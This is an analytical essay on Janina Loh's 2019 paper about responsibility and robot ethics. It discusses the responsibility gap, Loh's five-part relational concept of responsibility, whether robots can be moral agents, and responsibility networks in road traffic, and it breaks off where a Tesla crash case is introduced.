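# Janina Loh's "Responsibility and Robot Ethics: A Critical Overview" (2019)

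## The paper and its five-part concept of responsibility

Janina Loh's *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* is a philosophical article about who is responsible when robots act. It appeared in the journal *Philosophies* on 8 November 2019, when Loh was working at the University of Vienna. Robot ethics deals with how people should build, use and treat robots, and with whether a robot could itself do right or wrong. Loh asks whether the traditional concept of responsibility, which developed around human beings, still works for robots or has to change. The article is theoretical, and in the abstract Loh rules out any advice on which robots should bear responsibility in which circumstances.

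Janina Loh is the paper's only author, though people often credit it to Janina and Wulf Loh together, probably because the two wrote a chapter on autonomous cars in 2017. Janina Loh states in two notes that parts of the article present thoughts from that chapter in a similar way, and in a third, note 11, credits Wulf Loh with the idea of using the philosopher Stephen Darwall's four types of autonomy to sort out what robots can and cannot do. The two also edited *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), where the author note uses "they" for Janina Loh. The theory of responsibility in the article comes largely from a 2014 German book that Loh published under the surname Sombetzki, so the references to Sombetzki are to Loh's own work.

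The article's citation record is modest. In late November 2024, the publisher's page for Pitt's special issue *Philosophy and the Ethics of Technology*, where it appeared, listed 18 citations and 6,968 views for it. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, listed five citing works in November 2025. Two are the Lohs' own edited volume and its introduction, a third is a literature review on whether artificial entities deserve moral consideration, and a fourth is a media studies work on robots. Only the fifth, by Mario Verdicchio and Andrea Perin (2022), is chiefly about responsibility. They argue that only humans are moral agents, since AI systems lack autonomy and sentience, and they oppose fully automated systems in medicine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* includes "Janina Loh (2019)" in a list of excellent introductions, but this may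 well refer to an introductory book Loh published in German that same year.

### The responsibility gap

Loh opens with the common worry that automation leaves dangerous responsibility gaps, citing Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). In such a gap, a machine causes harm and nobody seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it.

Matthias starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use. The operator decides on that basis and is therefore responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle,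 whose manual exists only as common knowledge. Someone who burns the house down with a candle in normal use is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to steer. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle relied on data it had collected after landing. Matthias also describes an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. Better workmanship cannot remove all such errors, because a system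 that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors to learn. Matthias concludes that in cases like these nobody has "enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

The conclusion covers only the particular thing the machine did, not the decision to sell such a machine. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. Much of the later debate is about whether that remaining responsibility is enough to fill the gap. Surveys of that debate, such as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) and Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), still introduce the problem through Matthias.

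Loh spends one sentence on the gaps, then turns to the more basic question of what responsibility requires and who or what could be expected to bear it. Until that is clear, it is hard to assess the claim that nobody is responsible.

### Robots and the three fields of robot ethics

Loh adapts a definition of "robot" from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. A robot is an electro-mechanical machine with an independent body, at least one processor, sensors that collect information about the world, and effectors that turn signals into mechanical processes. It also behaves autonomously, or appears to, and can influence its environment. Anything that fails one of these six conditions is not a robot in the strict sense. Loh therefore excludes computers, chatbots, drones and the da Vinci surgical system, leaving them in a "large grey area" for others to explore. This boundary has proved hard to maintain.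 Loh and Loh repeat the definition almost unchanged, but in a volume that includes a chapter on the chatbot Replika.

Loh sorts robot ethics into three fields. In the first, philosophers ask whether robots can be moral agents, which can act morally and answer for what they do. In the second, they ask whether robots are moral patients, which deserve moral consideration whether or not they can act morally. This field includes questions about robot rights and relationships with robots, and in it only humans answer for accidents. Loh considers the robots of 2019 candidates for moral patiency but not for moral agency. Both fields contain what Loh calls exclusive approaches, which classify a robot by its individual properties. The third field consists of inclusive approaches, which place agency and responsibility in the interaction of humans and nonhumans.

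Loh had only recently added the inclusive field. Loh's earlier German article on the subject, *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2017), covers only the other two. *Roboterethik* (2019), Loh's German introduction, includes all three and is organized much like the English article, with a chapter on the fields followed by one on responsibility in each.

### The minimal definition

Loh approaches responsibility through the history of the word. The adjective "responsible" appeared in France in the thirteenth century and in Germany in the seventeenth, but people began to use it systematically only in the nineteenth, which Loh connects with the industrial revolution. The ideas of duty and guilt work well enough when one person wrongs another directly, but they work badly when an action passes through many hands and several levels of command. People needed a way to sort out who must answer for what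 in such cases. On Loh's account, the concept of responsibility is therefore meant to handle complexity, which is a reason not to assume that it must fail when applied to complicated machines.

Loh uses the etymology to derive a "minimal definition", which the 2017 article describes as the smallest common denominator of all talk about responsibility. It has three components. First, being responsible means being answerable, or able to give an account of one's actions. Second, the concept is normative. People call the sun responsible for melting candle wax only as a figure of speech, since the sun cannot explain itself. Calling someone responsible for a killing names a cause, but it also demands that the killer explain the act and accept guilt. Loh's third component is a "psycho-motivational constitution", meaning that the responsible subject is an autonomous person who is able to take the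 responsibility on and has judgement and a capacity for reflection.

Etymology does not obviously support all of this. The link between "responsible" and responding suggests that a responsible being must be able to respond. The claim that it must also be an autonomous person is a substantive theory of responsibility, which is common but disputed among philosophers. Oimann and Tollon describe the dispute as one between being responsible and holding responsible. On the first view, facts about an agent, such as its capacities, settle whether it is responsible, and blame is correct when it fits those facts. On the second, which goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and attitudes such as resentment and gratitude make someone responsible when they are fitting. Oimann and Tollon place authors in the "being responsible"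 camp if they ground responsibility in capacities such as autonomy or control, and by that test the minimal definition belongs there too.

This choice matters a good deal for robots. If capacities come first, we can find out whether a robot is responsible by examining the robot, but if practice comes first, we would also have to ask whether resenting a robot could ever make sense. Loh does not argue for the capacity view over the practice view. The inclusive approaches later in the article do challenge the capacity view, but on different grounds.

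### Five places to fill

Someone who answers has to answer for something and to somebody. Responsibility is therefore a relation, and Loh gives it five "relational elements", places to fill in any complete statement of who is responsible. The running example is a stolen book:

- The subject is the one who is responsible. Here it is the thief.
- The object is what the subject is responsible for: the book or, more accurately, the theft.
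- The authority is the one to whom the subject must answer, in this case the judge.
- The addressee is the one toward whom the subject is responsible, and the reason the matter comes up at all. That is the book's owner.
- The normative criteria are the standards that apply. For the thief, these are in the criminal code.

The subject may be an individual or a group. If it is a group, it is also necessary to work out how much responsibility each member has. Members may delegate, share or divide the responsibility, and any one of them may end up with all of it, some of it or none.

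Loh argues that the objects of responsibility are ultimately all actions and their consequences, whether people are said to be responsible for children, for a father's glasses waiting at the optician's, for robberies, or for what they did last week. Being responsible for a child, for example, means being responsible for doing what secures the child's well-being. Objects also lie either in the past or in the future, and it is not always clear which. "Humans are responsible for climate change" can mean that they brought about the present state of the climate, or that they have the task of improving it.

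Loh reverses the usual Latin labels for these two directions, calling backward-looking responsibility "ex-ante" (normally "before the event") and forward-looking responsibility "ex-post" (normally "after the event"). The 2017 article pairs the terms in the same way, so this is not a misprint from 2019. The plain-English glosses beside the labels are correct, and no argument depends on the Latin labels.

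The difference between the authority and the addressee matters more. Loh complains that theorists often merge the two or leave out the addressee as irrelevant. The authority calls the subject to account, either from outside, as a court does, or from within, as a person's conscience does. People generally recognise public authorities, which can impose sanctions, whereas private authorities have little power to punish. Since an authority needs the same abilities as a responsible subject, infants, animals and inanimate things cannot be authorities.

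The addressee is whoever the matter affects, and needs none of those abilities. In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) illustrate the addressee's role by imagining that the stolen book had no owner. The thief would then have no responsibility to answer for the theft. A babysitter might be a clearer example. The sitter answers to the parents, but because of the baby, who could hardly judge anyone. Since being affected requires no abilities, Loh can count as addressees beings, and even things, that could never be responsible themselves.

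Loh then stretches the idea rather far. Besides the owner, the addressees of the theft can include the citizens as a whole and the legal norm that the thief broke. But if a norm can be the addressee, the criminal code has two roles, as the standard for judging the thief and as the reason for judging at all, and it becomes hard to distinguish the addressee from the normative criteria. The distinction is clearest when a particular person or animal has been harmed. Coeckelbergh and Loh write that one identifies the addressee, like the subject, by a specific set of properties. That fits the 2019 article only if the properties required of the addressee are very different from those required of the subject and much less demanding.

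Finally, the criteria determine what kind of responsibility is at stake. The concept of responsibility contains no norms of its own. They come from law, morality, politics or business, so a single act can involve several responsibilities at once. "One is not allowed to kill somebody" can be a moral rule, a religious command or a law. A killer might answer to conscience for breaking the moral rule, to God for breaking the command and to a court for breaking the law. Loh accepts that norms need other norms to justify them and does not try to stop the resulting regress.

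Loh reports that Alfred Schütz, the first to treat responsibility explicitly as a relation, gave it only two elements, the object and the authority, and that later authors have proposed three to seven. Coeckelbergh and Loh insist that exactly five follow from the minimal definition, and refer to Loh's 2014 book for the proof. Some of the derivation is easy to reconstruct. An answer needs someone to give it, a topic, and someone who asked, and because responsibility is normative, it also needs standards. The addressee is harder to derive. Loh argues that the standards need a justification and that the addressee provides it, but a sceptic could reply that the justification of a standard is part of the standard.

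The scheme is useful even to a reader who doubts that etymology requires exactly five parts, because it shows which part is missing when there is a responsibility gap. In the case of the galloping robot dog, there is an injury to answer for, a child who suffered it, and presumably a court and a body of law, but no subject. Coeckelbergh and Loh also point to situations in which the culprit and the deed are known but there is no authority to answer to, and they argue that the traditional concept cannot cope with these either. Finding a responsible robot or manufacturer would not close such a gap.

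### Capacities and degrees

Loh holds that a being needs three sets of capacities to be the subject of responsibility. The first is the ability to communicate. The second is autonomy, which for Loh includes knowledge of the consequences of an action, awareness of its context ("historicity"), personhood and a scope of influence. The third is judgement, which covers reflection, rationality and what Loh calls "interpersonal institutions" (promise, trust and reliability). Matthias's two conditions, knowledge of the facts and freedom to choose, both fall under autonomy. Loh therefore requires more than Matthias does, and a being with perfect control over its behaviour would not qualify if it could not explain itself.

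All of these capacities come in degrees. Some people communicate better than others, some situations leave more room to act than others, and everyone takes years to learn the skills. Loh concludes that responsibility also comes in degrees and that people should ascribe it in proportion. This softens Matthias's problem somewhat. Matthias says that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility", but in the examples the operator tends to bear none. On a graded view, a manufacturer who can foresee part of what a learning machine will do might keep part of the responsibility for it.

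Still, responsibility need not come in degrees just because the capacities it requires do. Driving skill comes in degrees, but a driver either has a licence or doesn't, depending on whether their skill reaches a certain level. Responsibility could work the same way, and Coeckelbergh and Loh come close to saying so when they write that a person can bear responsibility "if and only if" one can reasonably assume that the person has all the properties. Personhood is also an awkward item on the list because it looks more like a status than a skill, and it is unclear what it would mean to have half of it.

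If responsibility comes in degrees, one needs a rule for combining the three capacities, and Loh gives none. A machine might score 0.9 out of 1 for communication, 0.6 for judgement and 0 for autonomy. Averaging the scores would make it responsible to degree 0.5, but if the weakest capacity sets the limit, the result is 0. Loh's footnote to the claim about degrees cites Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 paper on fuzzy sets, which things can belong to partially. In Zadeh's system, the degree to which several conditions hold together is the lowest of their separate degrees. That rule also fits Loh's view that a responsible subject needs all three capacities.

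## Can a robot be a responsible agent?

People who deny that robots can be responsible usually say that robots lack the necessary capacities, which for Loh are communication, autonomy and judgement. In section 5.1 of *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh replies that a machine might have substitutes for these capacities that are good enough. Loh doesn't number the steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

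1. A responsible being needs communication, autonomy and judgement, and it can have more or less of each.
2. A machine need not have them in the way humans do. It is enough if its behaviour plays the same role when people evaluate it morally.
3. Machines can match some kinds of autonomy in this way, though not all.
4. How far a machine gets depends on its algorithms, and especially on whether they allow it to learn.
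5. Some robots learn a little, but hardly any learn in situations where something moral is at stake.
6. So robots could be responsible in a limited sense, but the robots of 2019 are not responsible yet, or only barely.

The idea of substitutes carries most of the weight. The link between algorithms and learning is the weakest part.

### Wallach and Allen's scale

The idea of substitutes comes from *Moral Machines* (2009), in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen ask what it would take to build an "artificial moral agent". They treat moral agency as a matter of degree that depends on autonomy and sensitivity to values. A hammer has neither, while an autopilot has a little of both. The autopilot's designers and users still control it completely, and its values are theirs, so Wallach and Allen say it has operational morality. A machine with functional morality can assess and respond to a moral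 challenge itself, but only humans are full moral agents.

Driverless trains are an example of operational morality. Engineers program them to stop whenever there are people on the track, even though the sudden halt might injure passengers. The engineers weighed the risks to both groups long before the train set off, which works as long as they can foresee the situations it will meet. According to an article in Philosophy Now, a machine needs functional morality once its designers can no longer predict how it will respond to new inputs. Matthias's responsibility gap arises at the same point, so functional morality would be most useful where it is hardest to find a responsible human.

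Wallach and Allen do not require such a machine to understand or feel anything. A computer can represent emotions without having any, and they think it might likewise function as if it understood what symbols mean. This approach, called functional equivalence, treats a machine's behaviour as if it showed a human capacity, provided that it plays the same role in moral evaluation. Loh counts it as a version of the weak AI thesis, which holds that machines can only simulate mental capacities, whereas the strong AI thesis holds that they could really have them. Loh's label is a little too definite, because Allen, Wallach and Smit report in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that they disagree among themselves about strong AI. They add that engineers can work on acceptable behaviour whatever the answer.

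A bigger difference is in purpose. Allen and colleagues want machines that act as if they were moral because such machines will do less harm. They remark that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, and they leave open who should answer for the damage an artificial moral agent does. Loh uses the same as-if standard to decide who is responsible, which needs a further argument. A flight simulator can train pilots but can't carry passengers, and whether simulated judgement is good enough likewise depends on what people want from a responsible agent. Simulation may be enough if they want it to avoid harm, but this is much less clear if they want it to accept guilt, as Loh's minimal definition demands of a killer.

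### Four kinds of autonomy

Autonomy is the most difficult capacity for robots, and Loh follows Stephen Darwall in distinguishing four kinds. Personal autonomy is the ability to form values, goals and ultimate ends. Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's own moral principles. An agent has rational autonomy if it acts solely on the weightiest reasons, and agential autonomy if its behaviour is a genuine action, which external factors do not completely determine.

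Loh reserves personal and moral autonomy for humans, at least for the foreseeable future, but thinks that machines could match rational and agential autonomy. For rational autonomy, an algorithm can represent the weights of different reasons and select the heaviest. Loh suggests that a robot might match agential autonomy by changing its internal states without an external stimulus. This is a very low bar, because an alarm clock also changes its internal state without a stimulus until it rings, and nobody thinks that the ringing is a genuine action.

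If playing the right role is enough for rational autonomy, it is also unclear why it isn't enough for moral autonomy. Loh finds it hard to see how a machine could reflect on its moral premises or have what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, desires about which of one's desires to act on. But a machine that could state its principles, detect a conflict between them and revise them would play the role quite well. Loh doubts that anyone will build such a machine soon, but gives no reason why it would be impossible in principle.

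Leaving moral autonomy to humans also creates a problem for Loh. A responsible being needs judgement, which includes reflection. A robot that cannot reflect on its principles could therefore be responsible, at best, in situations where it never has to question them.

### The algorithm scheme

Loh next tries to tie the grades of moral agency to properties of algorithms. A determined algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. A deterministic algorithm also passes through the same sequence of states each time. Every deterministic algorithm is therefore determined, but some determined algorithms are not deterministic. For example, a program that puts names in alphabetical order, picking at random which name to compare first, is determined because it always produces the same list, but it is not deterministic because its steps vary.

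| Main type of algorithm | What the same input guarantees | Loh's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The same output by the same steps | Close to a hammer, perhaps neither operational nor functional |
| Determined but not deterministic | The same output, perhaps by different steps | Operational |
| Non-determined | No particular output | Functional |

Loh puts this forward tentatively, but also wrongly assumes that learning requires non-determined algorithms. Many learning programs use random numbers, for instance to try things out, and a computer usually calculates these numbers from a starting value called the seed. If a programmer fixes the seed and gives the program the same experiences again, it will go through exactly the same states and end up with the same skills, so it learns even though it is deterministic. A device that turns electronic noise into random numbers is non-determined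 but learns nothing. Yet Loh's scheme groups the learning program with the hammer and counts the noise device as a functional moral agent. Picking the first name at random would also raise the sorting program to the level of an autopilot, even though it would produce the same results.

Loh could say that non-determined algorithms are necessary but not sufficient for functional morality. This deals with the noise device but not with the learning program. A better defence would be that the learning program is non-determined because it responds differently to the same input after it has learned something. That is true if "input" means only the present stimulus, but then a lamp with a push button is also non-determined, since the same push turns it on one time and off the next. If "input" covers everything that has happened to the machine, the learning program is deterministic again.

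Language models show the problem more clearly. Keshet (2026) explains in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such a model calculates at each step how probable every possible next word or word fragment is. The operator can have it always take the most probable one or draw one at random according to the probabilities, and what the model has learned is the same either way. On Loh's scheme, switching to random draws would raise the model from near the level of a hammer to functional morality. Keshet's comment that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship" is about free will, but it applies equally well here. It would be simpler to drop the scheme and ask directly what a machine can learn.

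### Kismet, Cog and autonomous cars

Loh applies the scale to two robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and to autonomous cars. Kismet is a robotic head that moves its ears, eyes and lips and responds to voices. It communicates by babbling, and its reactions to very simple questions barely amount to judgement. Autonomy is its weakest capacity, since it does not learn and its operators and users control it completely. Loh agrees with Wallach and Allen that Kismet is operational, and compares calling it responsible to calling an infant or an animal responsible. There is at least a little room for debate about Kismet, but none about a hammer that hits someone's thumb.

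Loh also writes that Kismet's algorithms allow only "deterministic results". Taken literally, this would put Kismet close to the hammer rather than in the operational grade. Loh may have meant "determined", since the phrase describes results, not steps. But that reading requires Kismet to reach its results by varying steps, and Loh offers no evidence that it does.

Cog, a humanoid robot, learns by trial and error. After many attempts to make a toy car roll, it pushes the car only from the front or from behind, because the car does not move when pushed from the side. Nobody programmed this solution. Loh calls Cog a weak functional agent, or at least a very strong case of an operational one, and compares it to a very young child. But this treats learning in general as if it were moral learning. Functional morality was supposed to be the ability to assess moral challenges. In this example, Cog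 learns how a toy car moves and shows no sensitivity to values.

Loh thinks autonomous cars communicate and judge at least as well as Cog, but do not learn or use non-determined algorithms. Loh therefore classes them as operational and looks for responsible humans around them. This ranking is odd because it places a car that has to avoid killing people at a junction below a robot that pushes a toy.

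The claim that the cars do not learn was also doubtful in 2019, when developers were already using machine learning to train the software that recognises pedestrians and other vehicles. The claim is more plausible if it means that a car does not keep learning by itself on the road, since a manufacturer can train the software and then freeze it. This distinction matters for responsibility because a manufacturer can test a frozen system before selling it, whereas Matthias's adaptive lift keeps changing after the sale.

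Loh's overall verdict is unclear. Near the end of section 5.1, Loh writes that people can ascribe responsibility to artificial systems, though only in very restricted terms, but ends the same paragraph by stating that to this day they cannot, at least if responsibility is a competence that presupposes communication, autonomy and judgement. Perhaps the restricted responsibility is only functional and the denial concerns full responsibility. Yet Loh also holds that responsibility comes in degrees, in which case Cog ought to have a little of it. The denial would follow if an agent's weakest capacity limits its responsibility and robots have no personhood at all, since Loh counts personhood as part of autonomy. In that case, better learning would not make a robot responsible unless it also made the robot a person.

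### Moral learning since 2019

Loh justifies the denial by saying that a responsible being has to learn its skills, and that machine learning is impossible in moral contexts, or possible only in "weak" ones, but does not say what makes a moral context weak. The claim about machine learning was rather strong even in 2019, as Allen and colleagues had already mentioned in 2006 a learning model for informed consent and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions.

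It is plainly out of date. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the morality of these systems has become a major research topic because people are giving them consequential roles in fields such as health care and finance. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is about measuring something close to Wallach and Allen's second dimension. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes criteria for treating language models as artificial moral agents. One is functional autonomy, the practical ability to carry out complex moral tasks and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight. Another, treated as an aspiration, is moral imagination, which includes recognising the strengths and limits of competing moral theories. That is close to a functional version of the moral autonomy that Loh reserved for humans.

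Most of these systems are not robots in Loh's sense, which requires a body and excludes chatbots. Loh also thought that machines could gain moral experience and situational judgement only if they had bodies. This idea goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and has guided the design of robots such as iCub and Roboy, which are meant to develop as children do. But the definition was too narrow even for Loh's own argument, because Loh names MedEthEx, an expert system for medical ethics that has no body, as one of the very few robots with functional morality.

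None of this proves that language models are responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that favourable ratings of a model's moral answers tell us about the people who rate them, and do not show that the model understands morality. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable standpoint of its own. Keshet goes further and argues that responsibility requires commitments, which an agent must understand and recognise as its own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's moral statements.

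Keshet argues partly that models trained on text have no contact with the world their words describe. That objection would not count against Cog, which learned about toy cars by pushing them, but the demand for commitments would. That demand also directly challenges functional equivalence. Loh could avoid much of this dispute in 2019 because machines did little that looked like moral judgement. Now that they produce moral reasoning on request, it matters much more whether acting as if one had judgement is enough.

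### Three other answers

If engineers built a robot that had consciousness and emotions and could criticise its own values, it would seem to meet all of Loh's conditions. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth values many things above philosophy and has thought carefully about why. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her new life, as Ann does of hers. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

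Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is in Beth's position. Its engineers gave it values that it did not arrange to have and cannot get rid of. Learning does not change this, because a robot needs some goal before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, the machine is trained to collect as much reward as possible, and programmers decide what counts as a reward. If this is right, a better Cog would be no closer to responsibility than the old one. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that robots cannot be partially responsible either, which would rule out even Loh's restricted kind.

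But humans also start life with desires they did not choose and cannot easily drop, such as the desire to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that it matters how the desires arise, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than growing up. Yet they accept Mele's view that compulsion does not need an agent behind it. If so, evolution can compel as well as a programmer can, and it is hard to see why a robot's first goal would undermine responsibility more than a baby's.

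Hakli and Mäkelä describe a tyrannical soldier who brings up his son to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but he later rejects nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could do this. But if that is the difference, their own example also suggests that responsibility depends on the ability to revise one's values, which is a capacity and not a fact about the agent's history.

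In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) starts from the practice of holding people responsible, which Loh's capacity view leaves aside. Praise and blame respond mainly to behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's reasons. Someone who helps only to impress bystanders often gets the same approval as someone who helps out of kindness. Gogoshin concludes that these practices track and train the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms, and that a robot with that capacity would be a responsible agent, even without consciousness or moral autonomy.

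This does not mean a robot has to be sensitive to praise and blame. Humans need that sensitivity to learn the norms, but Gogoshin says machines do not, because design can produce the same compliance. Gogoshin leaves it to others to find out whether anyone can program moral norms, but thinks self-driving cars already come quite close to the robots the argument is about. Loh puts the same cars in the operational grade.

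Gogoshin's standard is very low, since a driverless train that always stops for people reliably follows the norms of its limited environment. Gogoshin admits that it is unclear how wide a range of situations a robot would have to handle. Gogoshin also concedes that robots cannot feel guilty and that there may be no point in blaming them, but replies that an agent can be responsible even if active blame is never appropriate. That may be true, but Gogoshin derives responsibility from what people actually do, and so cannot easily set aside the part of the practice that robots fail. Expecting guilt and offering forgiveness are as much a part of it as rewarding good behaviour.

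Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, set the standard much higher. They think a responsible agent needs normal powers of deliberation and must be aware of its decisions as its own. It does not need a will free of outside causes, which they think humans lack too. AI systems may have a good deal of autonomy, but they are not aware of their decisions in this way, so only humans are moral agents. Verdicchio and Perin quote part of Loh's minimal definition in support, although Loh goes on to ask whether machines could match the capacities it lists.

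They demand self-awareness because they see responsibility as a way to prevent wrongdoing. Sanctions do this partly by sending a message, which works only if both the offender and society can regard the deed as the offender's own. They think nobody would see an accident as the AI system's own deed. This is partly a claim about human psychology, and it may not stay true as machines become more lifelike, since people already get angry with machines.

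A machine that was aware of its decisions as its own would qualify as a responsible agent, so the argument doesn't favour humans as such, either. Verdicchio and Perin largely take for granted that no artefact is conscious. They also treat self-awareness and sentience as the same requirement, though a mouse can presumably feel pain without thinking of its decisions as its own.

Verdicchio and Perin would treat a harmful AI system much as some legal systems treat dangerous offenders who are not responsible because of serious mental illness. The authorities could suspend, reprogram or destroy it to prevent further harm, but the duties and responsibility would stay with the people who made or used it.

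## Responsibility networks and the responsibility gap

When a robot injures a person, somebody may have to answer for it, even if no robot is responsible for anything yet. Loh discusses this problem in section 5.2 of *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, within the field of robot ethics that treats robots as moral patients and holds only humans responsible.

### Robots as moral patients

Loh counts even landscapes, houses and smartphones as moral patients, because Loh thinks a thing can deserve moral consideration even if it has only instrumental value, meaning that it matters only because it is useful to somebody. Many philosophers reserve the term "moral patient" for beings that matter for their own sake. Whether any robot is a moral patient in that stricter sense is controversial, but in Loh's sense even a robot vacuum cleaner is one.

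Some arguments for protecting robots do not need the stricter sense. Immanuel Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it makes people brutal, and Loh compares this with Kate Darling's argument that robot rights would help people to remain humane. Loh also mentions the European Parliament's idea of making some robots "electronic persons", which it suggested in 2017 and dropped in 2020. The idea fits poorly in Loh's second field, which is about how to treat robots, because the Parliament wanted advanced robots to be liable for the damage they cause, and that would make them subjects of legal responsibility.

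Loh has users decide how such a robot behaves by personalising it, while manufacturers and distributors, or the law, set the framework values, which are part of the program and which users cannot change. Loh calls the users' part "competence" and the other part "competence-competence", a German legal term for the power to decide who has which powers. For example, the owner of a care robot might choose how often it gives reminders about medicine, while the manufacturer decides that it must never hold anyone down. In a 2018 German forerunner of the article, Loh left both kinds of decision to the designers, adding only that users might take part.

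This division works as long as somebody settled the behaviour that caused the harm. In the case of Matthias's adaptive lift, nobody did.

### The network and the road traffic example

Some theorists deal with such cases by speaking of responsibility without naming a subject, for instance by assigning it to "the system". Loh doubts that this helps, and in the German article dismisses "the system" as an empty word. Loh instead adopts the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser's idea of a responsibility network, a step the German article credits to Wulf Loh. A network still has subjects, but there are many of them, responsible for different things.

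Loh gives responsibility networks six features:

- They are enormous.
- It is very hard to identify the subjects, or other elements such as the authority and the normative criteria.
- They occur where it is unclear whether anyone can define concrete responsibilities at all.
- They combine several different responsibilities.
- The parties usually hold different positions. One party may be the subject of one responsibility, the object of another and the authority for yet another.
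- The relational elements often overlap.

Parents' responsibility for their children illustrates the overlap, because parents answer for their children's well-being and the children are also the reason they have to answer. Loh adds that a family is not a responsibility network, so overlap alone does not make one. Loh's examples of such networks are responsibility for the climate, the global financial market and road traffic.

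Two of the six features describe people's confusion about who is responsible. Calling a situation a responsibility network is therefore partly just saying that it is unclear who should answer for it. The useful part of the idea is the advice to break the situation up, or, as Coeckelbergh and Loh put it, to have responsibility "unbundled properly".

Loh uses road traffic as an example of a responsibility network. The parties include drivers, car owners, the companies that sell cars, programmers, designers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public. None of them could answer for road traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility, such as getting from A to B safely and quickly (moral and economic), designing pleasing roads and pavements (aesthetic), and preparing children and young drivers for the ethical challenges of traffic (moral). Legal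 and political norms define further responsibilities.

Each responsibility in the network has its own authority, addressee and criteria. Loh does not specify them, but they are easy to supply for a driving instructor, who is responsible for the quality of the lessons. The authority is the office that licenses instructors, the criteria are the rules of the profession, and the addressees are the learner and everyone the learner will later meet on the road.

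Loh holds that all parties in a responsibility network are responsible to the extent that they have the necessary capacities. The rule is little help in dividing responsibility for most accidents, because the people involved are usually normal adults with much the same capacities. A driver who hits a cyclist and the instructor who taught that driver twenty years ago may be equally good at communicating and judging. Only "scope of influence" on Loh's list of capacities could separate them. If it means influence over this particular accident, the division of responsibility depends almost entirely on it, and Loh says almost nothing about how to measure it.

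### The car's place in the network

Loh says that an autonomous car cannot be a subject in this network because there are always humans who are better qualified. This conflicts with Loh's own rule that parties are responsible as far as their capacities allow, which implies that a party with weak capacities should have a little responsibility, however capable the others are. For example, we don't excuse a twelve-year-old cyclist from all responsibility because there are adults on the road. Loh would do better to say that the car falls below some minimum capacity, but that would mean giving up the claim that responsibility is simply a matter of degree.

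The car can still be an object of responsibility, or even an addressee, and Loh concludes that robots can be part of the network as moral patients in these roles. Being an object does little to set the car apart, since people are also responsible for brakes and traffic lights. Being an addressee would be more interesting, but Loh gives no example, and the case of the stolen book suggests that a car doesn't qualify. The thief has to answer because of the book's owner, not the book. If a car has only instrumental value, then someone who dents it likewise has to answer because of the people who own or use it. A robot that mattered for its own sake could be an addressee in its own right, but Loh does not argue that cars matter in this way.

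In *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems*, Loh and Loh (2017) describe a network of engineers, the driver and the autonomous driving system. They argue that the car and its driver together form a hybrid system, which can bear a shared responsibility different from that of the other parties. But as long as the car has something like a driver, that person must make the morally relevant decisions that traffic rules do not cover.

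The German article describes a dilemma of this kind. A self-driving ambulance is taking a badly injured teenager to hospital when another teenager steps into the road. If the ambulance brakes suddenly, the patient will die, and if it drives on, it will kill the pedestrian. On the 2017 view, a driver in this ambulance would have to choose, which is a lot to ask of someone who may have been sitting idle until a second earlier.

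The two accounts therefore agree that a human answers for the moral decisions, but they disagree about the car. In the 2017 account, it is part of a unit that bears responsibility, whereas in the 2019 account it is only something that people are responsible for or toward. Loh's theory of groups allows a member to have no share of the responsibility, so the accounts could be reconciled by treating the car as such a member of the hybrid system. But the driver would then bear all the responsibility, and it is hard to see what the hybrid system would add. The German article falls between the two accounts. It lists the driving system as a member of the network and leaves some doubt about whether we can release it from responsibility entirely, but it also denies that the system can be a subject.

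Hakli and Mäkelä reject the 2017 idea more directly. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they argue that humans and robots cannot form hybrid agents that are morally responsible for what they do.

### A crash in Key Largo

Loh does not apply the network to an actual accident. A good case to try it on is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a jury had to divide fault for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker.

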